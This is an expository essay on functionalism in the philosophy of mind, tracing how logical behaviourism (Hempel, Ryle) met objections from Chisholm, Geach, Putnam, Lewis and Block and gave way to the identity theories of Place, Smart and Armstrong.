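# Functionalism in the Philosophy of Mind: Keeping What Logical Behaviourism Got Right While Treating Mental States as Real

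## The mind-body question and the behaviourist answer

The mind-body problem is the question of how mental states such as pains, beliefs and desires relate to the body and to the physical world in general. Take someone with a toothache who groans, holds their jaw and rings the dentist. The groan is a sound, the phone call consists of moving fingers and lips, and the dentist can see the decay in the tooth, but it is harder to say what the ache is. "My wisdom tooth aches" seems to put the ache in the tooth, yet a dentist who took the tooth apart would not find it, and an ache that nobody felt would hardly count as an ache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes two conflicting strands in the common-sense idea of pain, only one of which treats a pain as a condition of a body part.

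Functionalism is one answer to the mind-body question. Functionalists hold that a state is an ache because of its causal role: what typically causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it produces. Two of the theory's founders, D. M. Armstrong and David Lewis, meant it partly to repair an older theory, logical behaviourism. The repair is hard to understand without knowing why behaviourism attracted people, and the explanation begins with dualism.

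### Dualism and its two difficulties

Dualism is the view that a mind is a different kind of thing from a body. In the version that descends from the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, bodies occupy space, obey mechanical laws and can be inspected by anyone, whereas a mind has no location, obeys no mechanical laws and can be inspected only by its owner. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, called this the "official doctrine" and described it as giving each person two parallel histories, a public one that includes events such as groans and a private one that includes events such as aches.

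One difficulty is explaining how mind and body affect each other. A decayed tooth has to produce an ache, and the wish to be rid of the ache has to make an arm reach for the telephone. If the mind has no size, weight or motion, it is unclear how it could move anything. Ryle added that interactions between the mind's history and the body's could not, by definition, belong to either, so neither introspection nor laboratory experiment could ever detect one.

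The other difficulty concerns knowledge. On the dualist picture, a friend can observe only the groan, so he has to reason by analogy ("when I groan like that, I have an ache, so presumably he has one too") and can never check the result. Ryle argued that if words like "witty", "stupid" and "sane" named events that only their owner could inspect, then for all an observer could tell, the people we class as lunatics might have inner lives as rational as anyone's. Yet teachers, magistrates and friends apply such words every day, mostly get them right, and know how to correct their mistakes, as they did long before any philosopher had a theory about it.

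Neither difficulty refutes dualism. A dualist can accept, as a basic fact with no further explanation, that minds move bodies, and can defend the belief in other minds as the best available explanation of what other people do. But both difficulties still count against dualism, and a theory that avoided them would have a considerable advantage.

### Some vocabulary

A state is a condition that something is in, for a moment or for years, such as having a toothache or believing that the dentist opens at nine. Philosophers distinguish types of state from tokens, which are particular cases of a type. A toothache on Monday and another on Friday are two tokens of one type. The distinction matters because "every toothache is some physical state or other" is a much weaker claim than "toothache is one particular type of physical state".

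A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Brittleness, for example, is the tendency to break when struck. A glass is brittle even if nothing ever strikes it, so a thing can have a disposition without ever displaying it.

Some statements are true by meaning. Anyone who understands "all bachelors are unmarried" can see that it is true, and nobody needs to interview bachelors to find out. Others are true by discovery: people could talk perfectly well about lightning for thousands of years without knowing that it is an electrical discharge. Philosophers call statements of the first sort analytic and knowable a priori, and statements of the second sort synthetic and knowable only a posteriori. (Whether these pairs of terms always line up is a dispute of its own.)

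Materialism is the thesis that everything is physical, including minds. It does not settle whether the link between an ache and the body follows from what "ache" means or has to be discovered, and much of the argument between behaviourists and their successors is about this question.

### What logical behaviourism is

Logical behaviourism is the thesis that statements about mental states mean the same as statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. In deliberately simple examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry tends, all things being equal, to moan or cry out and to keep rubbing his jaw. "Amelia is thirsty" means that if someone offers Amelia water, she will be disposed, all things being equal, to drink it.

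This is a much stronger claim than the platitude that aches make people moan. A logical behaviourist does not think of the ache as one thing and the tendency to moan as another thing that the ache produces. To have the ache is to have the tendency, much as being brittle is tending to break. The translation mentions nothing going on inside Henry at all. (The phrase "all things being equal" carries a lot of weight here, and critics soon leaned on it.)

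Scientific behaviourism is a different doctrine from logical behaviourism, although the two developed together and share a name. John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner, the psychologists most closely associated with it, wanted to explain human and animal behaviour by laws connecting stimulus with response. Theirs was a programme for an experimental science, to be judged by its results, whereas logical behaviourism is a claim about what words mean. A psychologist could leave inner states out of the laboratory and still think that "toothache" names one. Skinner came close to this position when he insisted, in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter, though not public". A strict logical behaviourist would deny that there is a private toothache to classify as physical.

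### Hempel: from toothache to test sentences

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, named logical behaviourism in a 1935 paper, "The Logical Analysis of Psychology". According to Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, Hempel coined the phrase in a parenthesis to distinguish his project from Watson's. Hempel belonged to the logical positivists, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s whose members wanted to unify the sciences and discard questions that no observation could settle. They held that a statement gets its meaning from the conditions under which we could verify it.

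On this view, the meaning of "Paul has a toothache" is given by what would show it to be true. Hempel answered with a list of test sentences. As Crawford reports them, some concern what Paul says, his gestures and the rest of his visible behaviour. Others concern his blood pressure and digestive processes, and one concerns processes of a certain kind in his central nervous system. According to the University of Vermont's *Mini-Assignment for Hempel's "The Logical Analysis of Psychology"*, Hempel lettered the conditions from a to e and called the list partial.

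Every item describes something that observers other than Paul could in principle check, and none contains a mental word. So if the meaning of the original sentence lies in its test conditions, physical vocabulary can express all of it. Hempel generalised this result, holding that every meaningful psychological statement can be translated into one that uses "only the concepts of physics" (quoted in Wallis, *Philosophy's Convergence Towards Cognitive Science*). A psychological statement with no such translation would have no test, and therefore no meaning. For Hempel, the traditional mind-body problem then goes away, because if "toothache" is shorthand for physical facts like these, it makes no sense to ask how the ache is related to them.

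### Ryle: many-sided dispositions

Ryle reached a position that looks similar, but for different reasons. He was an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, with no programme for unifying science, and he thought dualists had made what he called a category mistake, which is to present facts of one logical kind as if they belonged to another. His best-known illustration is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way in which everything the visitor has already seen is organised, not another building. Ryle thought that people make the same mistake when they look for the mind behind intelligent behaviour.

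Ryle's example of intelligent behaviour is a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose. A clumsy man might make the same movements, but Ryle argued that the clown's audience admires the visible tumbling as the exercise of a skill, not a second, hidden performance inside the clown's head. A film of the act doesn't show the skill because a skill is "a disposition, or complex of dispositions", not an event, whether public or private.

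Ryle also argued that the hidden performance could not explain what makes an act intelligent, as dualists wanted it to. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an inner act of planning comes first. People can plan well or badly, so the planning would itself need earlier intelligent planning, and so on, and nobody would ever get started. At some point a performance has to be intelligent because of how the person carries it out. Ryle noticed that someone can plan shrewdly and act stupidly, which is hard to explain if the shrewdness of an act comes entirely from the plan.

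The dispositions Ryle had in mind are many-sided. Brittleness shows itself in more or less one way, whereas a careful driver does many different things depending on the road. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett compares such dispositions to a bank balance. A balance consists of the bank's dispositions to honour payments up to a certain sum, charge interest at a certain rate, release notes from its machines on request, and so on through a huge system of interlocking if-thens. It would be a mistake to look for an overdraft in the vault, as if it were an object stored there. Dennett concedes that the comparison makes the theory look slightly better than it is, because a bank can and must spell out its if-thens completely, whereas Ryle declined to define vanity or wit by any list of inputs and outputs.

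Ryle's position was more guarded than the textbook formula in two other ways. First, he did not try to get rid of mental vocabulary. His careful agent is "ready to detect and correct lapses", and detecting a lapse is itself a mental achievement. Second, he did not extend the treatment to every mental word. His claim, quoted in *Ryle on mind and language* (2014), was about "many of the cardinal concepts" for describing human behaviour. Alston, in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, points out that words for feelings and sensations are the most obvious exceptions. A toothache is a sensation, so it is a poor illustration of Ryle's view.

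### Why the doctrine was attractive

Suppose for the moment that the general thesis is true, and that mental words stand for dispositions to behave. It would have four merits.

1. It explains how we know other minds. If having a toothache is being disposed to moan and hold one's jaw, then a friend who sees Henry do these things has the ordinary sort of evidence that we have for any disposition. The friend may be wrong, since Henry could be pretending, but there is no wall between the friend and the fact.

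2. It explains how people teach and learn mental words. Skinner put the puzzle neatly, in another passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's collection: how does anyone teach a child to use "toothache" correctly when the teacher has no contact with the child's tooth? If the word is about what the child does and tends to do, parent and child are both looking at its subject matter.

3. It explains why pain and pain behaviour seem linked by meaning. Someone who has never heard of nerve fibres can understand the word "pain" perfectly well. Someone who thinks that pain has nothing to do with wincing, complaining or trying to make it stop seems not to have grasped the word.

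4. It explains how mind fits into a physical world. Nobody supposes that a brittle glass contains an immaterial brittleness that reaches out and breaks it. If aches and beliefs are dispositions of living bodies, then the question of how an immaterial thing moves an arm does not come up.

The fourth merit needs a qualification, because neither Ryle nor the positivists would have called themselves materialists. Ryle regarded both materialism and idealism, the view that matter reduces to mind, as answers to an improper question. Hempel and his colleagues thought the dispute was a pseudo-problem. Materialists could still claim this merit for their own view without rejecting the question, and many did.

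### Was there ever such a doctrine?

Students usually learn that philosophers first held that mental words mean behavioural ones, found that this was false, and moved on around 1960 to the view that mental states are brain states as a matter of discovered fact. Crawford calls this "shadow history", Richard Watson's phrase for stories that philosophers keep telling despite knowing they are not quite right. He complains that the textbooks have merged two doctrines. Ryle proposed links between mind and behaviour that were true by meaning, and he used many mental words to state them. The positivists proposed links between mental states and purely physical descriptions, which Crawford argues were meant from the start to be true by discovery.

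Hempel's own test sentences largely support Crawford. Nobody learns from the meaning of "toothache" that toothaches go with changes in blood pressure, let alone with particular processes in the central nervous system. People used the word competently before anyone knew about either. As an account of what ordinary speakers mean, the list would be a strangely obvious mistake, so it seems more likely that Hempel was doing something else, though some commentators have concluded that he did make this mistake.

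A 1933 letter from Rudolf Carnap, another leading positivist, to Herbert Feigl supports the same conclusion. In the letter, which Crawford quotes, Carnap offered a sentence about an electrochemical condition in N.'s body as one translation of "N. has a visual image of a house". He then agreed with Feigl that the two sentences were "only synthetically equivalent". Carnap counted one sentence as a translation of another if each could be derived from the other using natural laws as well as logic. Few people today would call that translation, which partly explains how the misreading arose. Crawford also notes that Hilary Putnam, whose attack on logical behaviourism did much to shape its reputation, cited no positivist who held the view he was attacking.

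Crawford's case is stronger for Carnap than for Hempel. Carnap said outright that such equivalences could be synthetic, but for Hempel, Crawford has to rely mostly on the kinds of items on his list. And Hempel did tie the list to meaning, through the principle that a statement's content lies in its test conditions. One could read him as holding that logic guarantees that "Paul has a toothache" has some physical equivalent, and that science has to find out which. On that reading, the textbooks are wrong about the particular translations but less wrong about the thesis behind them.

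The correction also affects the list of merits. A link that physiologists discover cannot explain how a child learns the word "toothache", or why denying any tie between pain and wincing sounds like a misunderstanding. The second and third merits therefore belong only to a behaviourism about the meaning of mental terms, which is closer to Ryle's than to Hempel's. On Crawford's account, this behaviourism also led to Armstrong's and Lewis's kind of functionalism, which draws its definitions from common-sense psychology and leaves science to find the underlying states.

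## Why dispositions to behave are not enough

If "Henry has a toothache" means that Henry has certain dispositions, then it should be a contradiction to say that he has a toothache but lacks those dispositions, just as it is a contradiction to say that a bachelor is married. So a critic of logical behaviourism needs only a coherent story about such a case, not a real example, and several well-known objections take this form. But the objection that the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, calls probably the most influential starts with the attempt to write out one of the behaviourist's definitions in full.

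### The circle of belief and desire

A behaviourist can't define "Gene believes that it will rain" simply as a disposition to take an umbrella, put on a raincoat and so on. Gene may enjoy singing in the rain, in which case he can expect a downpour and do none of these things (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is better to say that Gene will take an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, but "wants" is a mental word that the behaviourist must then define.

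Wanting to stay dry can't simply be a disposition to do what keeps one dry, because people who want to stay dry sometimes shelter under trees that leak. It is closer to a disposition to do what one *believes* will keep one dry, but that definition uses the word we set out to define. We might say more generally that to believe something is to be disposed, whenever one wants an end, to act in ways that will achieve it if the belief is true. This covers Gene whether he likes the rain or not, but it relies on "wants", which we have just explained in terms of belief.

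The objection is usually named after Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who both published versions of it in 1957. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer, who stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market as a penance for once refusing to help at his father's bookstall there. Geach imagined him waiting for an expected shower. Johnson's belief that it will rain leads him to stand hatless in the open, but nobody could recognise this as the behaviour of someone expecting rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance. A man who expected sunshine and wanted to stay dry might stand there in the same way.

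Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A logical behaviourist has to say what each mental word means using only words for behaviour and outward circumstances.
2. What a belief disposes people to do depends on what they want, and what a desire disposes them to do depends on what they believe.
3. So an accurate definition of either will mention the other, or some further mental state.
4. If we replace that mention with its own definition, the original word returns.
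5. So the behaviourist cannot get rid of both words, and the translation fails.

People who expect rain tend to say so, but defining belief through speech leads to the same circle, as Chisholm found in *Perceiving*. A. J. Ayer had suggested that believing in unicorns is partly a matter of being disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. But noises refer to things only because people use them to, so we first need a behavioural account of reference. Rudolf Carnap had offered one, on which a word's meaning for a speaker is roughly the condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it.

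Chisholm imagines that Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes to the question "Hund?". On Carnap's account, the fox then meets the condition for Karl's word "Hund", even though "Hund" means dog. Adding "more often than not" doesn't help if this is the only fox Karl has ever come across, because then the fox fails to meet the condition for his word "Fuchs". The natural repair is to refer instead to the condition that Karl must *believe* the object meets. Carnap later conceded that a definition of reference should use the notion of belief.

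Ryle could reply that he never promised such definitions, and that an account of how mental words relate to one another needn't reduce them to something else, just as a map can show every town by its relation to other towns. This seems a fair defence of Ryle, but it requires giving up the thesis that statements about minds mean the same as statements about behaviour.

A behaviourist can better defend the thesis by no longer defining mental states one at a time. Perhaps no belief amounts to a disposition by itself, but a person's whole combination of beliefs, desires and other states does, much as Dennett's bank balance is a whole system of interlocking if-thens. But different combinations can produce the same dispositions, as with Johnson and the man who expects sunshine. Asking each of them what he expects would tell the combinations apart only if we held further mental states fixed, because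 their answers depend on what they take the question to mean and whether they want to tell the truth.

David Lewis, in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), put the behaviourist's problem in terms of order. A behaviourist may define one experience by means of others only if the others can in principle drop out again, and that requires a hierarchy in which some come first. Belief and desire offer no obvious candidate to go first. (Lewis's own way of defining mental states jointly, without a hierarchy, depends on treating them as causes.)

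### Pain without pain behaviour

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argued that no statement about behaviour follows from the meaning of "she is in pain". Pain might seem a better candidate for a behavioural definition, because a person can groan without the kind of beliefs that lead someone to take an umbrella. According to Putnam, no philosopher by the 1960s still held that all talk of minds translates into talk of behaviour. But many still thought that the meaning of "she is in pain" implies some statements about behaviour, such as "people in pain normally wince or complain", even if these never add up to a translation.

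Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, sob or sweat, and when they admit to being in agony, they do so in pleasant, well-modulated voices. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does, but have what they consider important ideological reasons for not showing it. A behaviourist could object that their untrained children presumably still howl. So Putnam supposed that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and sharing the adults' views about pain.

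That leaves the calm verbal reports, which some behaviourists did regard as the characteristic form of pain behaviour. Putnam's "super-super-spartans" give up talking about pain too, and pretend not to know the word. In private, one of them may think that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace the family. If pains were constructions out of behaviour, these people would have got rid of their pain by behaving this way, and they plainly haven't. Unless the story hides a contradiction, nothing about behaviour follows from "she is in pain" alone, not even a claim about how she would normally behave, because pain leads to groaning only in people with suitable beliefs and desires. The point about Gene's umbrella therefore applies to pain as well.

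Putnam compared pain with polio to show where behaviourists had gone wrong. Doctors recognised polio by its symptoms long before they found the virus. If "polio" had meant those symptoms, a doctor who suspected that a patient with all of them did not have polio would have been contradicting himself. Nor could the later discovery that some such patients lacked the virus have shown that they never had polio. "Polio" more plausibly meant the disease normally responsible for the symptoms, whatever it turned out to be. On this account, doctors could discover what caused polio and find cases without the symptoms. Putnam thought "pain" worked similarly. Wincing and groaning help us identify what the word refers to, but pain is what normally causes them, and Putnam held that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects".

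The comparison shows that people can learn a word from outward signs, and use those signs to apply it competently, even though the word doesn't stand for them. This considerably weakens the argument from how children learn "toothache". It doesn't refute behaviourism, however, because a behaviourist denies from the outset that pain causes groaning the way a virus causes a fever. Putnam also noted that polio and pain differ in one respect, since a person can have a severe case of polio without knowing it, which is impossible with severe pain.

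Behaviourists could answer that the super-super-spartans are a pseudo-possibility, because no test would distinguish them from people who really feel nothing. Putnam replied that this is true only of tests of *overt behaviour*, and that we could still examine their brains. Suppose human brains emitted waves that a simple scheme could decode into the person's unspoken thoughts, and the same scheme, applied to the super-super-spartans, yielded coherent complaints about pain. Chance would be a poor explanation for this result. The behaviourist might object that the super-super-spartans' brains could obey different laws, but the same objection would apply to every inference from laboratory chemistry to the composition of the sun.

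*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* offers the behaviourist a better reply. It argues that nearly all behaviourists claimed only that being in one state of mind rather than another makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. A super-spartan will answer truthfully if asked whether he is in pain. A super-super-spartan in pain would presumably scream if he lost faith in the ideology.

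This rescues something, but not, I.e. not obviously, a theory of what "pain" means.

The condition "if he lost his faith in the ideology" is about his beliefs, so the analysis is circular again. And a dualist who thinks that minds affect bodies could also accept the claim that there is "some difference or other".

Lewis described a case that removes even the discoverable difference. A person is totally paralysed and cannot show any experience he has. Laws as firm as those connecting ordinary people's pains with their groans guarantee that the paralysis will last for the rest of his life, no matter what happens. No if-then statement about his behaviour distinguishes his bad days from his good ones. The case is far-fetched, but a thesis about meaning has to hold in far-fetched cases too.

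A behaviourist could appeal to capacities instead of dispositions, since people may have a capacity without being able to exercise it. Block thinks this works for intelligence, because a paralysed thinker still has the capacity to answer sensibly. It doesn't seem to help with pain, because people who are not in pain also have the capacity to groan.

### The actor and the look-up machine

Lewis paired the paralytic with a perfect actor, who pretends to have an experience he doesn't have and will keep pretending for life, whatever happens. If he pretends to be in constant pain, he has every disposition that goes with it but feels no pain. So the dispositions are not sufficient for pain, just as the paralytic shows they are not necessary.

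A behaviourist will say that we tell pretence from the real thing by further behaviour. Malingerers, for example, relax when the doctor leaves the room. The behaviourist can then ask what entitles anyone to call a man an actor if nothing he would ever do gives him away. This is a reasonable question about our evidence, but the answer it invites, that nothing does, is hard to believe from the actor's side, because he remembers deciding to pretend and knows that he is comfortable.

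The actor case does not rule out a more modest behaviourism about intelligence, meaning the ability to think at all, because an actor has plans, beliefs and determination. As Block asks, how could something unintelligent pretend perfectly to be intelligent? One might therefore define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, an idea that descends from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test machines by typed conversation. Block's machine is a counterexample to that definition.

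There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through them and records on tape every string that reads as a conversation in which the second party's contributions are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on. The machine never works anything out, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

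To make the comparison exact, suppose that the programmers always choose the reply that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. Then Bertha and the machine match in what they type and in what they would have typed had the questions been different. Bertha thinks and the machine doesn't. Two systems can therefore share all their behavioural dispositions and capacities and still differ in mind, because of what goes on inside them. (Typing is not all of behaviour, but Block argues that the sensory inputs to a robot could be finite in number over a finite time, so that programmers could in principle catalogue responses to those as well.)

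Block's machine shows only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour rule out intelligence, not that anything intelligent must work as human beings do. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who traded, argued and made films with us, merely because their psychology ran on different principles.

Critics have pointed out that Block's machine could not exist. By his rough estimate, an hour's conversation allows about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that behaviourists were analysing a concept, so a counterexample need only be logically possible. He answers the complaint that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent" with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop crediting Jones with the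 brilliant chess, so ordinary judgements of intelligence already take account of how a performance is produced.

Dennett suggested adding the condition that the sensible replies must come from a process that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this is a condition on inner processing, which is what he was arguing for. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. This is somewhat plausible for the simple version, which has no information about events since the recording. But as Block says, an intelligent Robinson Crusoe would also lack this information. The behaviourist needs a failing that no thinker could share and that a longer tape could not fix, and it is hard to see what that would be.

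### Causes and if-thens

Putnam's comparison with polio assumed that pain causes groaning, and most people would agree. They say that the pain made Henry groan, and that remembering the dentist's closing time made him think of the telephone. According to Ryle, in a passage Block quotes, to have a disposition is for certain if-then statements to be true; it "is not to be in a particular state, or to undergo a particular change". But a bare if-then statement doesn't seem to make anything happen. If Henry's pain is just the fact that he groans in certain conditions, it can't also produce the groan. Lewis went further and called a pure disposition "a fictitious entity", holding that the word for it only helps to state a regularity.

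Ryle would have accepted much of this and denied that it was an objection. We say that a glass broke because a stone hit it, and also that it broke because it was brittle. Mentioning the brittleness tells us that this glass breaks when struck. It does not identify a second event, inside the glass, that helped cause the break. Similarly, to say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that boasting is the sort of thing he does when he sees a chance to be admired. He need not have felt a pang of vanity that caused him to boast. Ryle described his inquiry as "not into causes" but into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents". How a brain supports those habits is, in Dennett's phrase, a "wires and pulleys" question, and one can understand the habits without answering it, just as one can understand bank balances completely without knowing how the bank keeps its records.

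This is convincing about vanity, but much less so about a toothache that starts at three in the morning and wakes Henry up. Trains of thought are also hard to explain this way, since one thought can lead to another while the thinker sits still. Dennett reports that Ryle struggled for the rest of his life with the question of what the huddled, frowning thinker in Rodin's statue is doing. The thinker's outward behaviour fits too many different accounts of his thinking. Ryle wrote a series of papers on the question, none of which entirely satisfied him, and said he regretted how perfunctorily he had dealt with it in *The Concept of Mind*.

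Even brittleness may not support Ryle as well as he supposed. Something about the structure of the glass explains why it breaks when a china cup of the same shape might not, and "brittle" could be taken to refer to that structure. Lewis recommended treating supposed pure dispositions generally as states that we pick out by what they cause. Pain would then be a real inner state that could cause a groan. Its definition could mention beliefs and desires, provided that theirs could mention pain. It would also need to say only what pain *typically* does, so the paralytic could be in pain and the actor not. Lewis thought this last change would save a lot of trouble, because anyone who has tried to carry out the behaviourist programme knows that it is usually easy to find conditions that almost fit an experience, and that all the work is in trying to cover a few exceptional cases.

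## Mental states as inner causes: Place, Smart and Armstrong

U. T. Place argued in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) that treating pain as an inner state that causes groans need not be a return to dualism, since the inner causes might be processes in the brain. It can look like one because Ryle had tried to get rid of hidden inner causes.

Place was still a behaviourist about much of the mind. He thought a dispositional analysis was "fundamentally sound" for knowing, believing, wanting and intending. But he found an "intractable residue" of words for sensations, mental images and conscious experience that seemed to require some account of inner processes. Ryle had admitted that his own treatment did not cover sensations, so Place can be seen as improving Ryle's position, as Fisher (2022) suggests in *The Two Davids and Australian Materialism*.

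### Packing cases, clouds and lightning

Place's view became known as the identity theory. Many philosophers of the time thought logic alone ruled it out, because "ache" doesn't mean the same as any description of a brain process. Place agreed that the meanings differ. People can describe their aches without knowing that they have brains, and someone who says "she is in pain but nothing is going on in her brain" does not contradict himself. But Place thought the critics had confused two uses of the word "is".

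Place distinguished the "is" of definition from the "is" of composition. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is a definition, and anyone who understands the words can see that it is true. In "his table is an old packing case", the "is" states what the table consists of. "Table" doesn't mean "packing case", so we have to look to find out whether the sentence is true, yet nobody concludes that the table and the packing case are two objects. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" also used the "is" of composition.

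He suggested that we are tempted to infer two things from two meanings because the inference usually works. If every table were a packing case, we would come to treat tables as a kind of packing case, much as we treat red as a kind of colour. So descriptions that always apply together tend to become linked in meaning. The exceptions are cases in which nobody can make the observations for both descriptions at once. For example, a cloud looks like a fleecy mass with a changing shape from a distance, but from inside we see tiny droplets and call it mist. The meaning of "cloud" allows for the solid clouds of fairy stories, but real clouds are only masses of particles.

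Aches are a harder case, because nobody can move gradually from feeling an ache to observing nerve impulses, as one can walk into a cloud. Place's closer parallel was lightning, which is a motion of electric charges that we can't see however hard we look at a flash. We identify the flash with the motion of charges because the theory of electricity explains why people see a flash when they do. Their always occurring together would not be enough, since the tides vary with the moon's phases and nobody thinks that tide tables are records of those phases. So to establish that aches are brain processes, physiologists would have to explain people's reports of their aches by what happens in their brains.

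Some physiologists doubted that this was possible, because people report qualities that no brain process has. After looking at a bright light, for example, someone may report a green after-image, although there is nothing green in front of him or in his brain. Place replied that the man is saying he is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at a green patch of light. Place called it the phenomenological fallacy to suppose that the man is describing a green object on an inner cinema screen. Place's account doesn't need a green object but, as David Chalmers later objected, it leaves the word "experience" unanalysed.

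### Smart and strict identity

J. J. C. Smart, who had discussed these questions with Place at the University of Adelaide, at first resisted Place's view. He had gone further than Ryle, treating even "I have a toothache" as behaviour, a sophisticated sort of wince that reports nothing. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, still found this idea attractive but could not quite believe it, because someone who says he has an ache does seem to be reporting something. He proposed that the person is in fact reporting a brain process.

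Smart meant strict identity, so whatever is true of the process is true of the sensation. If the process takes place between Henry's ears, so does his feeling of toothache, however it seems to him. Smart later illustrated the point in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, with a professor of anatomy who is also the dean of the medical school. A visitor may know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does.

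Smart's main reason for identifying sensations with brain processes was economy. It seemed to him that science was on the way to explaining everything about human beings in physical terms. If aches were something extra that merely accompanied brain processes, they would need special laws relating them to configurations of perhaps billions of neurons. Herbert Feigl called such extras "nomological danglers" because they hang loose from the network of scientific laws. Smart did not think any experiment could decide between his view and dualism. He compared dualism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God had created the world about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded rocks. No evidence can count against Gosse's theory, but anyone who believes it has to accept millions of facts without explanation.

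The comparison is a little unfair to dualists, who at least have a reason to believe in something extra, since aches don't seem like anything in the brain. Smart recognised that economy could decide the question only if no philosophical argument forced us to accept dualism.

### Black's objection

Smart worried most about an argument he credited to the philosopher Max Black. It starts from the claim, which identity theorists readily conceded, that "ache" and "brain process" differ in meaning.

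1. If two terms with different meanings pick out one thing, they do so by different properties of it. "The Morning Star" picks out Venus by its appearance in the morning, and "the Evening Star" by its appearance in the evening.
2. So if an ache is a certain brain process, "ache" picks it out by one property and the physiologist's term by another.
3. The property that goes with "ache" cannot be a physical one. If it were, anyone who understood both terms could work out that aches are brain processes, without any research.
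4. So it must be a mental property, presumably the way the ache feels.
5. So the brain process has at least one property that is not physical.

This conclusion is property dualism, the view that there are no immaterial things but some physical things have non-physical properties. It would hardly have satisfied Smart, because it brings back the danglers as properties of brain processes instead of separate events.

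Smart replied that "ache" could pick out a brain process by a property that we describe in neither physical nor mental terms. He suggested that someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in them like what goes on when they are awake, with their eyes open, and really see an orange in good light. Similarly, someone who reports a pricking pain might be saying that something is going on like what goes on when a pin is stuck into them. Such descriptions leave open whether what is going on is physical. Smart called them topic-neutral, adapting a term that Ryle had used for words like "if", "or" and "because", which occur in conversations on any subject.

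A man who has never heard of doctors can see one come in and truly say "someone is in the room", and the person he is reporting is the doctor. In the same way, an ancient Greek peasant could report a brain process without knowing anything about brains. Smart thought this also explained why people find it so hard to say what sensations are like in themselves, since a report of a sensation, like the word "someone", doesn't specify what kind of thing is being reported.

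Smart was not certain that the reply worked, because it assumes that people can notice and report a likeness between two things even when they cannot say how the two are alike. This does seem to happen with faces, since many people can see a family resemblance without knowing what it consists in. But a critic can say that aches are different, because the sufferer knows that today's ache resembles yesterday's in hurting the same way. That brings back the property Smart wanted to do without.

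Chalmers objected that "something going on" is either too broad or too narrow. The phrase also covers the heartbeat of a person who sees an orange, but if we restrict it to experiences, the description is no longer topic-neutral. Smart answered that we should count only what *typically* goes on when someone sees an orange, and hearts beat at other times as well. This excludes the heartbeat, but a process is presumably typical of seeing an orange because seeing an orange causes it. David Lewis had already revised Smart's formula along these lines. Fisher reports that Lewis thought the topic-neutral description had to mention an experience's typical causes or effects, "not mere accompaniments".

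Materialists now have another way to resist Black's objection. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, points out that the objection depends on a theory of meaning in which every term applies only to things that meet conditions associated with it. Many philosophers abandoned that theory after Saul Kripke's work of the early 1970s. If "ache" can refer to a brain process without describing it, the objection's first step fails, and the word doesn't have to express a special property. But Polger adds that the older theory has been regaining popularity, so identity theorists may still need Smart's reply. Smart (2006) still called topic neutrality "absolutely vital" and believed that without it "we would be landed with property dualism".

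### Armstrong's synthesis

D. M. Armstrong, who became professor of philosophy at Sydney, seriously considered becoming a behaviourist but never did. In his 1966 essay "The Nature of Mind", he presented his own theory as reconciling Descartes's picture of the mind as something inner (the thesis) with the behaviourism he found in Ryle (the antithesis). Armstrong thought Ryle was right to build behaviour into our concept of mind. But it seemed to him as obvious as anything could be that when he thought without speaking, something was actually going on in him, and that this was his thought.

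Armstrong gave his solution its best-known form in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He wrote that the concept of a mental state is primarily that of a condition of the person that is "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". In the same passage, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Materialism, Then and Now* (2018), he wrote more briefly that "although the mind is not behaviour, it is the cause of behaviour". He added that some mental states are also apt for being brought about by a certain sort of stimulus. A toothache, for example, is the sort of state that a decayed tooth brings about and that makes people groan and hold their jaws. The word "apt" allows for exceptions. A super-super-spartan's pain can still be the sort of state that produces groans, even though he never lets himself groan.

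The definition was supposed to cover beliefs and desires as well as sensations. Place and Smart had kept Ryle's treatment of beliefs and desires, in Smart's case partly to limit the number of inner states. According to Fisher, Armstrong considered this reasoning a misuse of Occam's razor, which is a rule against multiplying *kinds* of thing. Someone who already believes in inner states such as aches adds no new kind by believing that desires are inner states too.

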